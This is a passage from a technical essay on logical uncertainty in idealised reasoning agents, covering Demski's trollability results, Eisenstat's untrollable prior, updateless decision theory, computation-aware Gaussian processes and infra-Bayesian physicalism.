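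The agent would have thought such swings unlikely. An agent that conditions expects its future credence to equal its present one on average, so when its credence in x is 1/9, it thinks there is at most a one in eight chance that the credence will ever reach 8/9. After ten upward swings, it has seen something it thought had less than a one in a billion chance of happening. If this happened with coins, a sensible agent would suspect a trick, because its world model would include hypotheses on which someone was playing one. But the prior over arithmetic includes no hypotheses about who is choosing the theorems.

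Demski combines the two moves to show that the agent's credences may never converge. He takes any sequence of theorems that the agent would see anyway and inserts extra theorems between them. These push the agent's credences in some open sentences down and then up, covering more sentences and pushing further each time. Some sentences must stay open forever, because otherwise one could sort the provable sentences from the refutable ones by waiting for each credence to reach 0 or 1. The agent's credences in these permanently open sentences swing forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

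An agent's beliefs about sentences that nobody will ever settle may not matter much, but the adversary can also manipulate its beliefs about many sentences that somebody will later prove or refute. Until then, the agent can be arbitrarily wrong about them, and it might bet heavily on a conjecture the day before seeing its disproof.

### Conditioning on provability and predicting the adversary

In the proof above, the agent conditions on the theorem y itself. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, it instead conditions on "y is provable", which is closer to what one learns from watching a theorem prover. The agent can still infer y because its prior includes the principle that whatever is provable is true.

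If the agent conditions on provability, the adversary has to target a slightly different statement, that x is irrefutable. It looks for a theorem y such that, if x is irrefutable, the agent gives at most 1/2 to y being irrefutable too. Then it proves "x implies y". If x is irrefutable, y must be as well, because a disproof of y would yield a disproof of x. Conditioning on the provability of "x implies y" therefore removes at least half of the credence in "x is irrefutable", but none of the credence in "x is refutable", because a refutable sentence provably implies everything. So the odds that x is irrefutable at least halve. The adversary can push the credence in x as low as it likes by repeating this, since x can't be true if it is refutable.

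This version protects a few more sentences. The adversary can lower the agent's probability for x only if the agent thinks x might be refutable, and can raise it only if the agent thinks x might be provable. It therefore can't manipulate an agent that is already sure x is undecidable. But the agent can't reach that certainty for every undecidable sentence, so the failure of convergence in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* still holds.

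Demski later showed that another possible defence, predicting the adversary, doesn't help. The idea is that an adversary might use a very simple procedure that the agent could work out. If the agent already expects to see a theorem, it will have a high credence in it, and conditioning on it will change little. But the adversary doesn't have to look for theorems that the agent doubts. It only has to use every theorem of arithmetic as its y sooner or later, in any order.

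The argument is easiest to follow in the version where the agent conditions on the theorems directly. Call the adversary's theorems t₁, t₂ and so on, where each has the form "x implies y" for some theorem y. After n of them, the odds of x have fallen by the factor

$$F_n = P(t_1 \text{ and } t_2 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } t_n \mid x)$$

Suppose the agent predicts so well that F_n never falls below some positive limit. At some point F_n must be less than twice that limit. From then on, the agent's credence that all the remaining t's are true, given x and the t's it has already seen, is above 1/2. But x and all the t's together imply every theorem of arithmetic, so every theorem must then have a credence above 1/2 too. The argument about the program D rules this out. F_n therefore goes to zero, and so does the credence in x.

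The agent can still protect itself by proving each y before the adversary uses it, since it then learns nothing new from "x implies y". This works as long as the adversary can't influence what the agent tries to prove next. But the agent's own theorem prover may also produce theorems in a misleading order. Demski worries less about outside adversaries than about agents that mislead themselves in this way, perhaps through an unlucky run of one-sided results.

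An agent that already gave probability 1 to every theorem would be immune, but its prior couldn't be computable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that probability functions that respect all deductive consequences exist one step above the computable ones, meaning that for any sentence, a procedure can produce estimates that eventually converge to the right probability. But nothing guarantees how close the estimate is at any given stage, so it is of little use to an agent that must act by a deadline. The paper concludes that these functions are "wholly unsatisfying" without such a guarantee.

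### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes Sam Eisenstat's way of keeping both conditioning and computability. The construction begins with a probability distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability.

1. Draw a sentence from μ and write it down.
2. Draw another, throwing back any sentence that contradicts the list so far by propositional logic alone, and add it to the list.
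3. Repeat step 2 forever.

The agent's prior credence in x is the probability that x appears anywhere on the list. Demski had already used lists like this to define priors. Eisenstat's idea was to treat the list as the order in which the agent learns facts. If the agent learns y first and z second, it conditions on "the first announcement is y" and then on "the second announcement is z". The agent reasons as if the announcements came from μ, whether or not they did.

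Suppose that the announcements so far settle neither x nor not-x. Then x could be the next sentence drawn. Its probability of coming next is at least μ(x), because throwing back other sentences can only increase its share. Once x is on the list it stays there, so the agent's credence in x is at least μ(x). By the same reasoning, not-x has at least probability μ(not-x) of coming next, and if it does, x can never appear. After any number n of announcements, therefore,

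$$\mu(x) \leq P_n(x) \leq 1 - \mu(\text{not-}x)$$

An adversary can't push the credence outside these bounds, whatever it proves and in whatever order, unless it actually settles x.

A simplified example shows how this changes the trick. Suppose that x, the various y's and their negations all have the same probability under μ, and ignore every other sentence. The agent has just heard the announcement "x implies y". The next relevant announcement is equally likely to be x, not-x, y or not-y. If it is x, then x is settled as true. Not-x and not-y both rule x out. If the announcement is y, the implication no longer matters, and x has a credence of 1/2. The credence in x is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, a smaller fall than to 1/3. More implications of this kind widen the gap:

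| Implications shown | Credence in x, ordinary prior | Credence in x, Eisenstat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.234 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 |

The right-hand column would also approach zero if the adversary had an unlimited supply of equally probable y's. But the probabilities in μ must sum to 1, so the adversary eventually has to use sentences much less probable than x. If y and not-y are each a hundred times less probable than x, a single implication lowers the credence in x only from 0.5 to about 0.4975, because the agent thinks x or not-x will almost certainly come up before anything about y does.

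The same idea shows that the agent's credence in x converges. Suppose μ(x) is 0.01. Choose a finite set of sentences large enough that μ gives a total probability of less than 0.0001 to everything outside it. If the agent imagines the announcements continuing, there is about a 99% chance that x comes up, or that something in the set settles it, before any sentence from outside the set appears. The sentences in the set have only finitely many combinations of truth values, so the real announcements eventually stop ruling out new ones. After that, new theorems can barely change the credence in x. A large enough set makes the remaining variation as small as one likes.

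Demski adds that the final credences depend only on which sentences are eventually announced, not on their order. If those sentences include every theorem, the final credences are fully coherent.

### What the repair leaves unprotected

The bounds are weak for most sentences. Fewer than a hundred sentences can have a probability above 0.01 under μ, since the total is 1. For every other sentence, the lower bound is 1% or less, and the guarantee allows large swings. Whatever margin is chosen, only finitely many sentences can exceed it. The agent's designer must therefore decide in advance which sentences to protect. This is awkward for families of similar statements, such as "the nth digit of pi is odd" for every n, because any cut-off would be arbitrary.

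Checking propositional consistency also takes a lot of computation, as it did for Garber's agent. And the agent expects someone to eventually announce either x or not-x, even if x is undecidable.

A deeper problem is that μ never changes. After an adversary has shown the agent fifty unfavourable implications about x in a row, the agent still expects the next sentence to be an ordinary draw from μ, with contradictory sentences excluded. It can't learn that someone is selecting evidence against x, or that a particular calculator is always right. A fixed μ also fits badly with how mathematicians reason. Many of them doubt that P = NP because so many ways it could have been true have failed. On Eisenstat's prior, such failures count only as far as the fixed probabilities in μ allow.

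### How the agent came to see the theorem

Despite these limits, Eisenstat's prior succeeds where the earlier ones failed because the agent conditions on having been told y, which is more specific than y itself. This distinction matters for factual evidence too. Demski reports a comparison someone made at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that works on such problems. If a person takes balls blindly from a ball pit and the first ten are red, most of the balls in the pit are probably red. But if the person is picking out red ones on purpose, the ten balls show little more than that the pit had at least ten red ones.

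In the example with four cases, the agent would do better if it knew that the adversary says "x implies y" only after proving y. It would then infer y, and its credence in x would stay at 1/2. The difficulty is designing a prior that lets the agent learn such things about its sources.

Appel's *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* tries to do this by adding a pool of small programs to Eisenstat's prior. Each program represents a possible rule about which sequences of announcements can occur, for example that whatever a certain machine prints is true. The agent discards a program if it takes too long, rejects something the agent has already heard, or rejects both a sentence and its negation. The remaining programs influence which sentence the agent expects next, in proportion to their weights. Such an agent could learn to trust a calculator whose results it can't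 check.

Appel also describes several problems with the proposal. Because the pool keeps growing, the agent expects the future to obey more rules than the past did. Some correct rules can end up forbidding both a sentence and its negation, so the agent becomes nearly certain that those rules will eventually stop applying. The agent also has trouble believing that neither s nor not-s will come up for an astronomically long time, since the method relies on one of them appearing fairly soon.

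In 2020, Demski proved that there is a general limit on such attempts. The result concerns a listener who hears a series of claims from a speaker and has three properties:

- For any list of statements that a program could generate, the listener gives some credence to the speaker reciting that list.
- The listener trusts the speaker, so its credence in a statement is 1 given that the speaker has made it. The speaker may choose what to say but doesn't lie.
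- The listener's credences in a statement and its negation never sum to more than 1.

Demski showed that no program can calculate the credences of a listener with all three properties. One of the listener's hypotheses is that the speaker is reciting the theorems of arithmetic. If the speaker does this for long enough, the listener's credence in the hypothesis can rise to, say, 0.6. For any given theorem, the listener then has a credence of at least 0.6 that the speaker states it at some point and, because it trusts the speaker, at least 0.6 in the theorem itself. By the third property, its credence in any refutable sentence is at most 0.4. A program that calculated these credences could therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is impossible for the same reason as before.

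Surprisingly, this can happen even when the listener isn't logically omniscient and the speaker is simple enough that the listener could predict each of its next statements by running a short program. The problem arises when the listener goes from predicting what the speaker will say to believing it. Eisenstat's prior avoids this problem by giving up the first property, since its fixed μ is a single, very restricted theory of the speaker. Demski has since suggested that the result is best understood as a negative answer to whether Eisenstat's prior can be modified to learn in richer ways.

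Conditioning on theorems seems to have drawbacks, given these results, and the original argument for it is also weaker than it seemed. After the trolling theorems, Demski noticed that an earlier self can endorse a later self's plans even if the later self doesn't condition on the proof. In the example of the 50-dollar ticket, today's agent knew that its routine would set the credence to 0.6. An agent usually wouldn't know the credence in advance, because its routine might do a long calculation first.

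Suppose today's agent thinks that, if the proof arrives, the routine is equally likely to produce a credence of 0.6 or 0 in the conjecture. Suppose also that it trusts the routine, so that it would adopt whichever credence it learned the routine had produced. Its credence given only the proof is still 0.3, the average of the two. But it now agrees that tomorrow's agent should buy the ticket if the routine produces 0.6 and not buy it if the routine produces 0, and it would pay nothing to have the routine rewritten.

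## The case for keeping logical uncertainty out of the world model

In the example of the 50-dollar ticket, today's agent was willing to let tomorrow's agent act on what its routine had calculated, without treating the result as an observation. This suggests a design in which the agent's world model contains only ways the world might be, with a probability for each, and a separate reasoner works out what they imply. The agent is still unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd, but that uncertainty is in the reasoner rather than the world model.

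One advantage of keeping logical uncertainty out of the world model is that every hypothesis has a definite content, even if nobody has worked it out. For example, the hypothesis that the screen is showing the digits of pi from the 87,653rd onwards already settles every digit that will appear. An agent that put its logical uncertainty into the model would have to replace this hypothesis with ten, one for each possible first digit, and nine of them would be impossible. There would be no right answer to how likely the next digit is to be a 4 under one of those nine. The same problem arose when the agent needed a credence that the primality test never fails, conditional on the generalised Riemann hypothesis being false.

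Because the prior covers only possible worlds, the agent can also keep the standard axioms of probability, which Hacking had to weaken. The explosion argument doesn't apply, since no hypothesis contains a contradiction. An adversary also can't manipulate the prior with well-chosen theorems, because a theorem rules out none of the possible worlds. The adversary might still mislead the reasoner, as easily as before if the reasoner conditions on theorems, but the damage would be limited to estimates that the agent can discard and recalculate.

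The division also makes it easier to recover from mistakes. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7 and the screen shows a 7, but a bug makes the reasoner calculate a 3. If the agent overwrites its old credences, its credence in the pi hypothesis drops to 0, and conditioning can never raise it again. If it stores its prior and its observations, and treats its current credences as the reasoner's latest estimate of what follows from them, it can fix the bug, repeat the calculation and arrive at 0.91. Likewise, the agent that used 1/10 as a placeholder for the likelihood can use its stored observation to replace its provisional credence of 0.5 once the reasoner has calculated the digit.

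An agent that treats both kinds of uncertainty alike could protect itself too, by keeping some credence in the hypothesis that its calculation is wrong. But it would have to anticipate the possible error. An agent that separates the two doesn't have to, though it needs memory to store every observation and time to repeat the inference.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction is the purest example of this design. A program's prior weight depends only on its length, so the agent can assign all the weights without knowing what any of the programs do, and running them is a separate task.

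Suppose the agent has seen the bits 0101 and considers only three programs. Program A has 10 bits and prints 01 over and over forever. Program B has 12 bits and prints 0101 followed by endless 1s. Program C has 9 bits, but it is slow and hasn't printed anything yet. A weighs four times as much as B, and C weighs eight times as much as B. If C never prints 0101, the next bit is 0 with probability 4/5. If C eventually prints 01010, that probability is 12/13, and if it prints 01011, the probability is 4/13.

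The agent has C's code, so its uncertainty about C is entirely logical. That uncertainty affects its prediction a good deal, but not the list of hypotheses or their prior weights. An agent with unlimited computing power, enough to tell even whether C will ever print anything, would not have this uncertainty. In that sense, Solomonoff's theory removes logical uncertainty by assumption. A real computer can only keep running the programs for longer. As it does so, the total weight of the programs it has found to fit the data rises towards M(x), but the agent can't tell how much weight is still missing.

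AIXI adds actions. Each of its hypotheses is a program q that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Write e for an observation together with its reward r, and m for the last step that the agent plans for. At step t, AIXI chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The last sum is the world model. It adds up the weights of all the programs that would return this sequence of observations and rewards if the agent took these actions. Everything to its left is planning. The agent picks the best action at each step and averages over what might happen next.

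Hutter also described a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only policies that fit in a program of l bits and take at most t steps per action. It searches for proofs that a candidate program never overestimates its expected reward, then follows the approved program with the highest estimate. This takes about t·2^l steps per action, or more than 10³⁰ when l is 100, so AIXItl is useless in practice. It still illustrates the division well, because Hutter replaced an infinitely powerful reasoner with a limited one that relies on proofs and left the weights on the hypotheses unchanged.

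These theories define what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the model, but they don't explain how a realistic reasoner should guess before it has a proof. A limited learner that simply copies Solomonoff's design predicts logical facts badly.

### Wei Dai's first updateless decision theory

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which introduced the first version of updateless decision theory (now called UDT1), has a place for such guesses. The agent is an algorithm S that receives an input X, consisting of all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y.

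1. The designer gives the agent a list of programs, P₁, P₂ and so on, that might be the universe. A program that contains the agent calls S as a subroutine, or runs something logically equivalent to S.
2. The designer also gives it preferences about how these programs run. If its preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, they amount to a probability for each program and a utility for each way that program could run.
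3. When the agent receives X, it considers each possible output Y. A "mathematical intuition" module estimates how the programs would run if S returned Y on input X. It gives a probability P_Y(E) to each combination E of execution histories, one history per program.
4. The agent returns the output with the highest expected utility:

$$Y^* = \arg\max_Y \sum_E P_Y(E)\,U(E)$$

The probabilities in step 2 are a fixed prior and represent factual uncertainty. All the logical uncertainty is in step 3. The agent may have a program's complete code and still not know how it would run, because the program may be too long to trace or may contain a disguised copy of S.

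Wei Dai illustrates the theory with counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov. Omega, a very good predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent starts with $100 and has just learned that the coin landed heads.

An agent that conditions on this sets the probability of tails to zero. It then compares having 0 dollars with having 100, and refuses to pay. UDT1 keeps the prior probability of 0.5 for each outcome. Let p be the module's probability that Omega predicts payment if S pays on heads, and q its probability that Omega predicts payment if S refuses. The two expected values are

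$$\text{pay: } \tfrac12\cdot 0+\tfrac12(100+10{,}000\,p) \qquad \text{refuse: } \tfrac12\cdot 100+\tfrac12(100+10{,}000\,q)$$

Paying is better whenever p exceeds q by more than 0.01. If Omega is always right, paying is worth 5,050 dollars and refusing is worth 100. The 0.5 in the sum represents factual uncertainty and comes from the prior over worlds, while p and q represent logical uncertainty and come from the module, which has to examine Omega's prediction code and estimate how its output depends on S.

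### What "updateless" means

An updateless agent chooses the policy (an assignment of an action to every possible input) that looks best from its prior, and follows it whatever it later observes. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, such agents choose the same policies as ordinary agents in normal problems, and differ only in some cases where other parts of the world depend on what the agent would do. They can also resist simple forms of blackmail, because a blackmailer who can predict a refusal gains nothing from making the threat.

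An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. Wei Dai shows this with an urn that contains five red and five white balls. The agent has to give a probability of red before each draw, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Suppose the first ball is red. The agent's next answer, r, makes a difference only in worlds where the first ball is red. The first two balls are both red in 2/9 of all possible orders, and red then white in 5/18. The agent therefore chooses r to maximise

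$$\tfrac{2}{9}\log r+\tfrac{5}{18}\log(1-r)$$

The maximum is at r = 4/9, the same answer that conditioning would give. But the agent never eliminated the worlds where the first ball was white. It could ignore them because its answer after seeing a red ball had no effect on them. With Omega, the agent can't ignore the tails worlds when choosing its answer on heads, because Omega's prediction makes that answer matter if the coin lands tails.

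As first posted, UDT1 chose the best output for the input it had received rather than a whole policy. This can fail when copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose Omega makes two copies, numbered 1 and 2, and each receives 10 dollars if one chooses A and the other chooses B. Copy 1 can't decide which output is better without knowing what the algorithm returns for the input "2", and copy 2 has the matching problem. Wei Dai fixed this in 2010, in a version known as UDT1.1. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the corrected rule as

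$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

Here f is a policy and M(f, E) is the probability the module assigns to the execution histories E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best policy, f*, before looking at its input, and then returns f*(X). In the example, it would choose between "A on 1 and B on 2" and the reverse. The two policies are equally good, but the copies run the same calculation, so they break the tie the same way and each get 10 dollars.

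### Protected inference

In a later discussion, Nesov said UDT's "secret weapon" is that it treats every observation as settling only indexical uncertainty, which concerns where the agent is among the worlds it considers. For logical facts, the agent relies on its own "protected" capacity for inference and doesn't use observations as evidence. For example, if a calculator displays "odd" for the digit of pi, the display becomes part of the input X, and the agent looks up its policy's output for that input. Its beliefs about pi come only from its own inference, so a broken or rigged calculator can't corrupt them.

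This protection has a drawback for agents with limited computing power. Nesov pointed out that UDT usually assumes an agent with more than enough computing power, which has nothing to learn about mathematics from outside. An agent that can't calculate the digit itself would want to use the calculator, and Nesov thought it would then need a more sophisticated theory. It would also have to decide whether to be updateless about its own module's results. Bets on logical coins make that question hard to avoid.

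Wei Dai called the treatment of logical uncertainty an open problem and assumed that the module exists. He also meant the rule of maximising expected utility with the module's probabilities as a placeholder. Once the agent fixes its output, a deterministic program can run in only one way, so if the module gives some probability to several histories, all but one of them are impossible. UDT1 therefore keeps impossible worlds out of the prior, but the agent's module must still consider them. Keeping them out of the prior still seems worthwhile, because a bad guess about one program's behaviour does not change the prior weight of any program. But without a working module, it is hard to tell how much the separation would help in practice.

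### Computation-aware Gaussian processes

Statisticians have built a working system of this kind for a narrower problem. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, such as the temperature at every point on a map. Its values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution, and a function k, called the kernel, gives the covariance between the values at any two points. The covariance is usually higher for points that are close together, so a reading in one town helps predict the temperature in the next.

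Given n noisy readings at the points X, the variance that remains at a point x is

$$k(x,x)-k(x,X)\,\hat K^{-1}k(X,x)$$

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the readings. The matrix K̂ describes how the n readings vary together, including their noise. Inverting it takes a number of steps proportional to n³, so ten times as much data requires about a thousand times as many steps. People therefore use approximations for large data sets, and usually report the resulting variance as if it were exact.

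Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, replace the inverse with an approximation C that improves with each step of computation. The total variance then splits into two parts:

$$k(x,x)-k(x,X)\,C\,k(X,x)=\underbrace{k(x,x)-k(x,X)\hat K^{-1}k(X,x)}_{\text{posterior variance}}+\underbrace{k(x,X)\,(\hat K^{-1}-C)\,k(X,x)}_{\text{computational uncertainty}}$$

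The posterior variance measures the uncertainty that would remain if the agent processed all its data perfectly. The rest of the agent's uncertainty is computational, and more computation on the same data would remove it.

Suppose a quantity has prior variance 1, and the agent has two readings of it, each with noise variance 1. Each reading then has a total variance of 2, and their covariance is 1, so

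$$\hat K=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat K^{-1}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Both readings have covariance 1 with the quantity itself, so processing both fully reduces the variance by the sum of the entries of the inverse, which is 2/3, and leaves a variance of 1/3. If the agent has processed only the first reading, C has 1/2 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The variance then falls by 1/2, which leaves a total variance of 1/2. The computational uncertainty is the difference between the two variances, 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

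For readings y₁ and y₂, the full estimate is (y₁ + y₂)/3 and the partial estimate is y₁/2. The 1/6 is also the squared difference between these estimates, averaged over the readings the agent might have received. The agent has both readings in memory, so the full estimate follows from what it knows, and its uncertainty about that estimate is logical.

Each step of the method processes some weighted combination of the readings, and the choice of combination matters:

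| Processed in one step | Total variance | Posterior variance | Computational uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| First reading only | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second reading minus the first | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Sum of the two readings | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The sum of the readings contains all their information about the quantity, so a single step is enough. A step spent on the difference between them is wasted, because the difference contains only noise.

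### Why this version works

In this method, the Gaussian process is the world model, and the reasoner is a program that solves a system of linear equations. The solution is a list of weights, one for each reading, that the agent needs to make predictions. The data and the kernel already determine these weights, but the reasoner treats them as unknown. It starts with a normal distribution over them and conditions on the result of each step of its calculation. The reasoner is thus itself a Bayesian agent, reasoning about the result of a calculation. The prediction at x then averages over the reasoner's remaining uncertainty about the weights.

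Wenger and colleagues point out that the result is exactly what the agent would get by conditioning its world model on the processed combinations alone. In the worked case, an agent that has processed one of its two readings is in the same position as an agent that took only one reading. No hypothesis in the model has to describe a world where the arithmetic comes out differently. The method is well behaved because unprocessed data behaves like data the agent hasn't seen. It doesn't extend easily to other problems, because the agent can't similarly treat the parity of a digit of pi as something it could have observed but didn't.

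The reasoner's starting distribution isn't arbitrary either. *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes* (Hegde, Adil and Cockayne, 2024) shows that if the agent's prior over functions is right, the distribution over the weights is right too. The world model therefore supplies the reasoner's prior, which Garber's method could not do for Einstein.

For a fixed kernel, the total variance never increases with further computation, never falls below the exact posterior variance, and reaches it after at most n useful steps. With the noise variance added, the total variance equals the largest squared error that the method can make on any function of a standard size, where the kernel defines size. Exact Gaussian processes have the same guarantee on error, but common approximations generally don't. In practice, this guarantee depends on the agent's guesses about which kernel is suitable and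 how large the true function is.

Knowing the split would help the agent decide whether to take more readings or do more computing. In the worked case, the total variance is 1/2. Processing the second reading would reduce it by 1/6, but no amount of computing can reduce the remaining 1/3. The method finds the total with little computation, but to find the two parts separately, the agent would need the inverse that it was trying to avoid. On a large problem, it would therefore know its total variance without knowing how much more computing could reduce it.

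### Experiments

The 2022 experiments used synthetic data and standard regression data sets with 5,287 to 57,247 training points and 9 to 26 input variables. Wenger and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, holding back a random tenth of the data for testing.

They first compared their method with a standard one based on conjugate gradients, which solves linear equations step by step. The two methods made identical predictions and their uncertainty estimates were nearly equal in quality, but the new method needed only half the computation because it got its variances from calculations it had already done. They then compared it with SVGP, a widely used approximation that summarises the data with a small set of "inducing points". Given the same points, the computation-aware version predicted better on every data set, even though they had tuned the kernel settings for SVGP. But it also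 needed more computation, which grew with n², while SVGP's grew at most in proportion to n.

In *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, Wenger, Wu and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation to linear in n. They also added a way to learn the kernel settings while learning which combinations of the data are worth processing. The table compares their method with SVGP on six data sets by average negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident errors heavily. Scores are averaged over five random splits, and lower is better.

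| Data set | Data points | SVGP score | Computation-aware score | SVGP time | Computation-aware time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinsons | 5,288 | −2.858 | −3.384 | 2 min 25 s | 1 min 27 s |
| Bike | 15,642 | −2.256 | −2.401 | 6 min 41 s | 8 min 10 s |
| Protein | 41,157 | 0.851 | 0.829 | 17 min 19 s | 13 min 48 s |
| KEGGu | 57,248 | −0.710 | −0.693 | 24 min 21 s | 22 min 3 s |
| Road | 391,387 | 0.149 | −0.291 | 2 h 8 min | 2 h 12 min |
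| Power | 1,844,352 | −2.104 | −2.103 | 5 h 8 min | 4 h 33 min |

The score improved most on Parkinsons and Road, and on Road the typical prediction error also fell from 0.277 to 0.159. On KEGGu and Power, the two methods were about equal. The computation-aware method used 512 combinations of the data, while SVGP used 1,024 inducing points. On Power, the computation-aware method's 95% intervals also contained closer to 95% of the test values than SVGP's did.

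These results show that tracking computational uncertainty is practical, but they don't isolate its benefit. SVGP tended to learn a higher noise level and smooth its predictions too much, so better kernel settings probably explain some of the difference. Limiting computation also still worsened the scores. An exact Gaussian process, feasible only on the two smallest data sets, scored −3.645 on Parkinsons and −3.472 on Bike. On Bike, an older inducing-point method reached −3.017, well ahead of the computation-aware one. The new method works only for regression with normally distributed noise, and it needs more graphics memory than SVGP on very large data sets.

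### When the reasoner misjudges its own errors

A separate reasoner is useful only if its stated uncertainty is about right. The most popular version, which uses conjugate gradients, often overstates its uncertainty, sometimes dramatically, so its estimate is much closer to the truth than the variance suggests. Hegde, Adil and Cockayne trace this to a misuse of Bayes' rule. The method uses the data to choose which combination to process next, so the choice itself carries information about the answer, but the update treats the combination as if the reasoner had chosen it without using the data. In the ball pit example, too, how someone selected the red balls mattered as much as their colour.

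One can test whether the reasoner is calibrated by drawing a true function from the prior, generating data from it and running the reasoner. If the reasoner is calibrated, the truth will look like a typical draw from its final distribution. Hegde, Adil and Cockayne prove that a calibrated reasoner makes the whole Gaussian process calibrated. They propose a version based on Gauss–Seidel iteration, an older method that updates one weight at a time in a set order. Their version works well when the agent needs predictions at only a few points and can run only a few steps.

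Hegde, Pförtner and Cockayne (2026), in *Affine Tracing*, extend the guarantee to nearly every method whose steps are affine, meaning each new estimate is a fixed linear function of the old one plus a constant. The only condition is that the method stays at the correct solution once it gets there. Conjugate gradients are not affine. This leaves a trade-off, because the fastest methods tend to be badly calibrated and existing calibrated ones have converged slowly. The paper also automates the mathematics for turning an ordinary solver into a calibrated one, which makes it practical to try faster affine methods. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) extends the approach from linear equations to functions of matrices, such as the matrix logarithm.

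### A proposal for AI systems

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a similar separation for advanced AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it to pursue goals. It combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which answers questions. Both are meant to represent their uncertainty explicitly to reduce the risk of overconfident predictions. The paper describes a research plan rather than a finished system, and Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it.

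## The case for a joint model of computations and physics

Some physical events depend on calculations that the agent hasn't done. What a reliable calculator displays depends on the digit of pi, and what Omega pays depends on how the agent's own program would respond to a request for $100. In UDT1, the mathematical intuition module has to discover such connections by studying the code of each possible universe. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2021, makes them part of the hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a belief about the outputs of programs together with the state of the physical world. Logical and factual uncertainty therefore share one model but lie on separate axes. (Kosoy has since renamed the theory "formal computational realism".)

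Kosoy told Daniel Filan, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), that physicalism uses the theory of logical uncertainty to describe an agent as part of the world, but adds nothing to the theory itself. AIXI's hypotheses predict the agent's observations, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera. The laws of physics are about fields and particles, so AIXI needs complicated "bridge rules" to connect fields to pixels. AIXI would also take seriously the idea that throwing a towel over its camera changes the laws of physics, because a program that simulates ordinary physics until every pixel goes black, and then changes a constant of nature, is only slightly longer than one that simulates ordinary physics throughout. A description of the same exception in terms of particles would be extremely long, because a camera is a complicated object with no special place in physics.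 Kosoy and Appel wanted hypotheses about the world itself, with a general method for finding the agent in it.

### Beliefs as sets of distributions

A Bayesian agent describes its beliefs with a single probability distribution. Suppose it is betting on a bent coin and knows only that the chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.7. It must choose one probability, perhaps 0.5, and will pay up to 50 dollars for a ticket worth 100 if the coin lands heads. Another kind of agent keeps every distribution in the range and values each option at its lowest expected value across them. It will pay at most 30 dollars for a ticket on heads and at most 30 for a ticket on tails, but up to 100 for the pair, because one of the two always wins.

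*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that Levi called such a set a credal set. The set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes credal sets as a simple way to represent Knightian uncertainty, which no single distribution can express.

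Kosoy told Filan that if the set is averaged into one distribution, an agent whose hypotheses are all slightly wrong can fail to learn even what some of them get right. Suppose that in a sequence of bits every even-numbered bit is 1, and the odd-numbered ones are 1 nine times out of ten. Hypothesis A is right about the even bits but treats the odd ones as fair coin tosses. Hypothesis B is right about the odd bits but gives each even bit only a 0.8 chance of being 1. Each pair of bits shifts the odds towards B by about 16% on average, so a Bayesian agent with only these two hypotheses becomes nearly certain of B and never learns that the even bits are always 1. A hypothesis that fixes the even bits and allows any distribution over the odd ones avoids this. The problem matters for an agent smaller than its world, because such an agent can't expect any of its hypotheses to be exactly right.

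Kosoy and Appel also let the weights in a distribution sum to less than 1, and call the result a contribution. A belief Θ is a closed, convex set of contributions that contains, along with any contribution, every smaller one. If L is a non-negative loss, which the agent wants to keep low, its expected loss is the worst value in the set:

$$\Theta(L)=\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\sum_x\theta(x)\,L(x)$$

Contributions are useful when the agent supposes something. A Bayesian agent that supposes a program outputs 0 normally sets the probability of every other case to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Here the agent skips the rescaling, so a distribution that gave 0.7 to output 0 becomes a contribution with a total weight of 0.7.

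### Hypotheses over programs and physical states

Let R be a finite set of programs and Σ a finite set of possible outputs. Γ is the set of all functions from R to Σ, so each element of Γ is a table that lists one output for every program. If R contains only two programs, which print the parities of the 87,653rd and 87,654th digits of pi, Γ has four tables, and three are wrong. The wrong tables resemble impossible worlds but cause much less trouble, because the agent doesn't draw further conclusions inside a table. A wrong output therefore doesn't imply anything else, such as a billion-dollar payoff. Each table also assigns outputs to programs that never halt, which is harmless because nobody will ever see evidence against those outputs.

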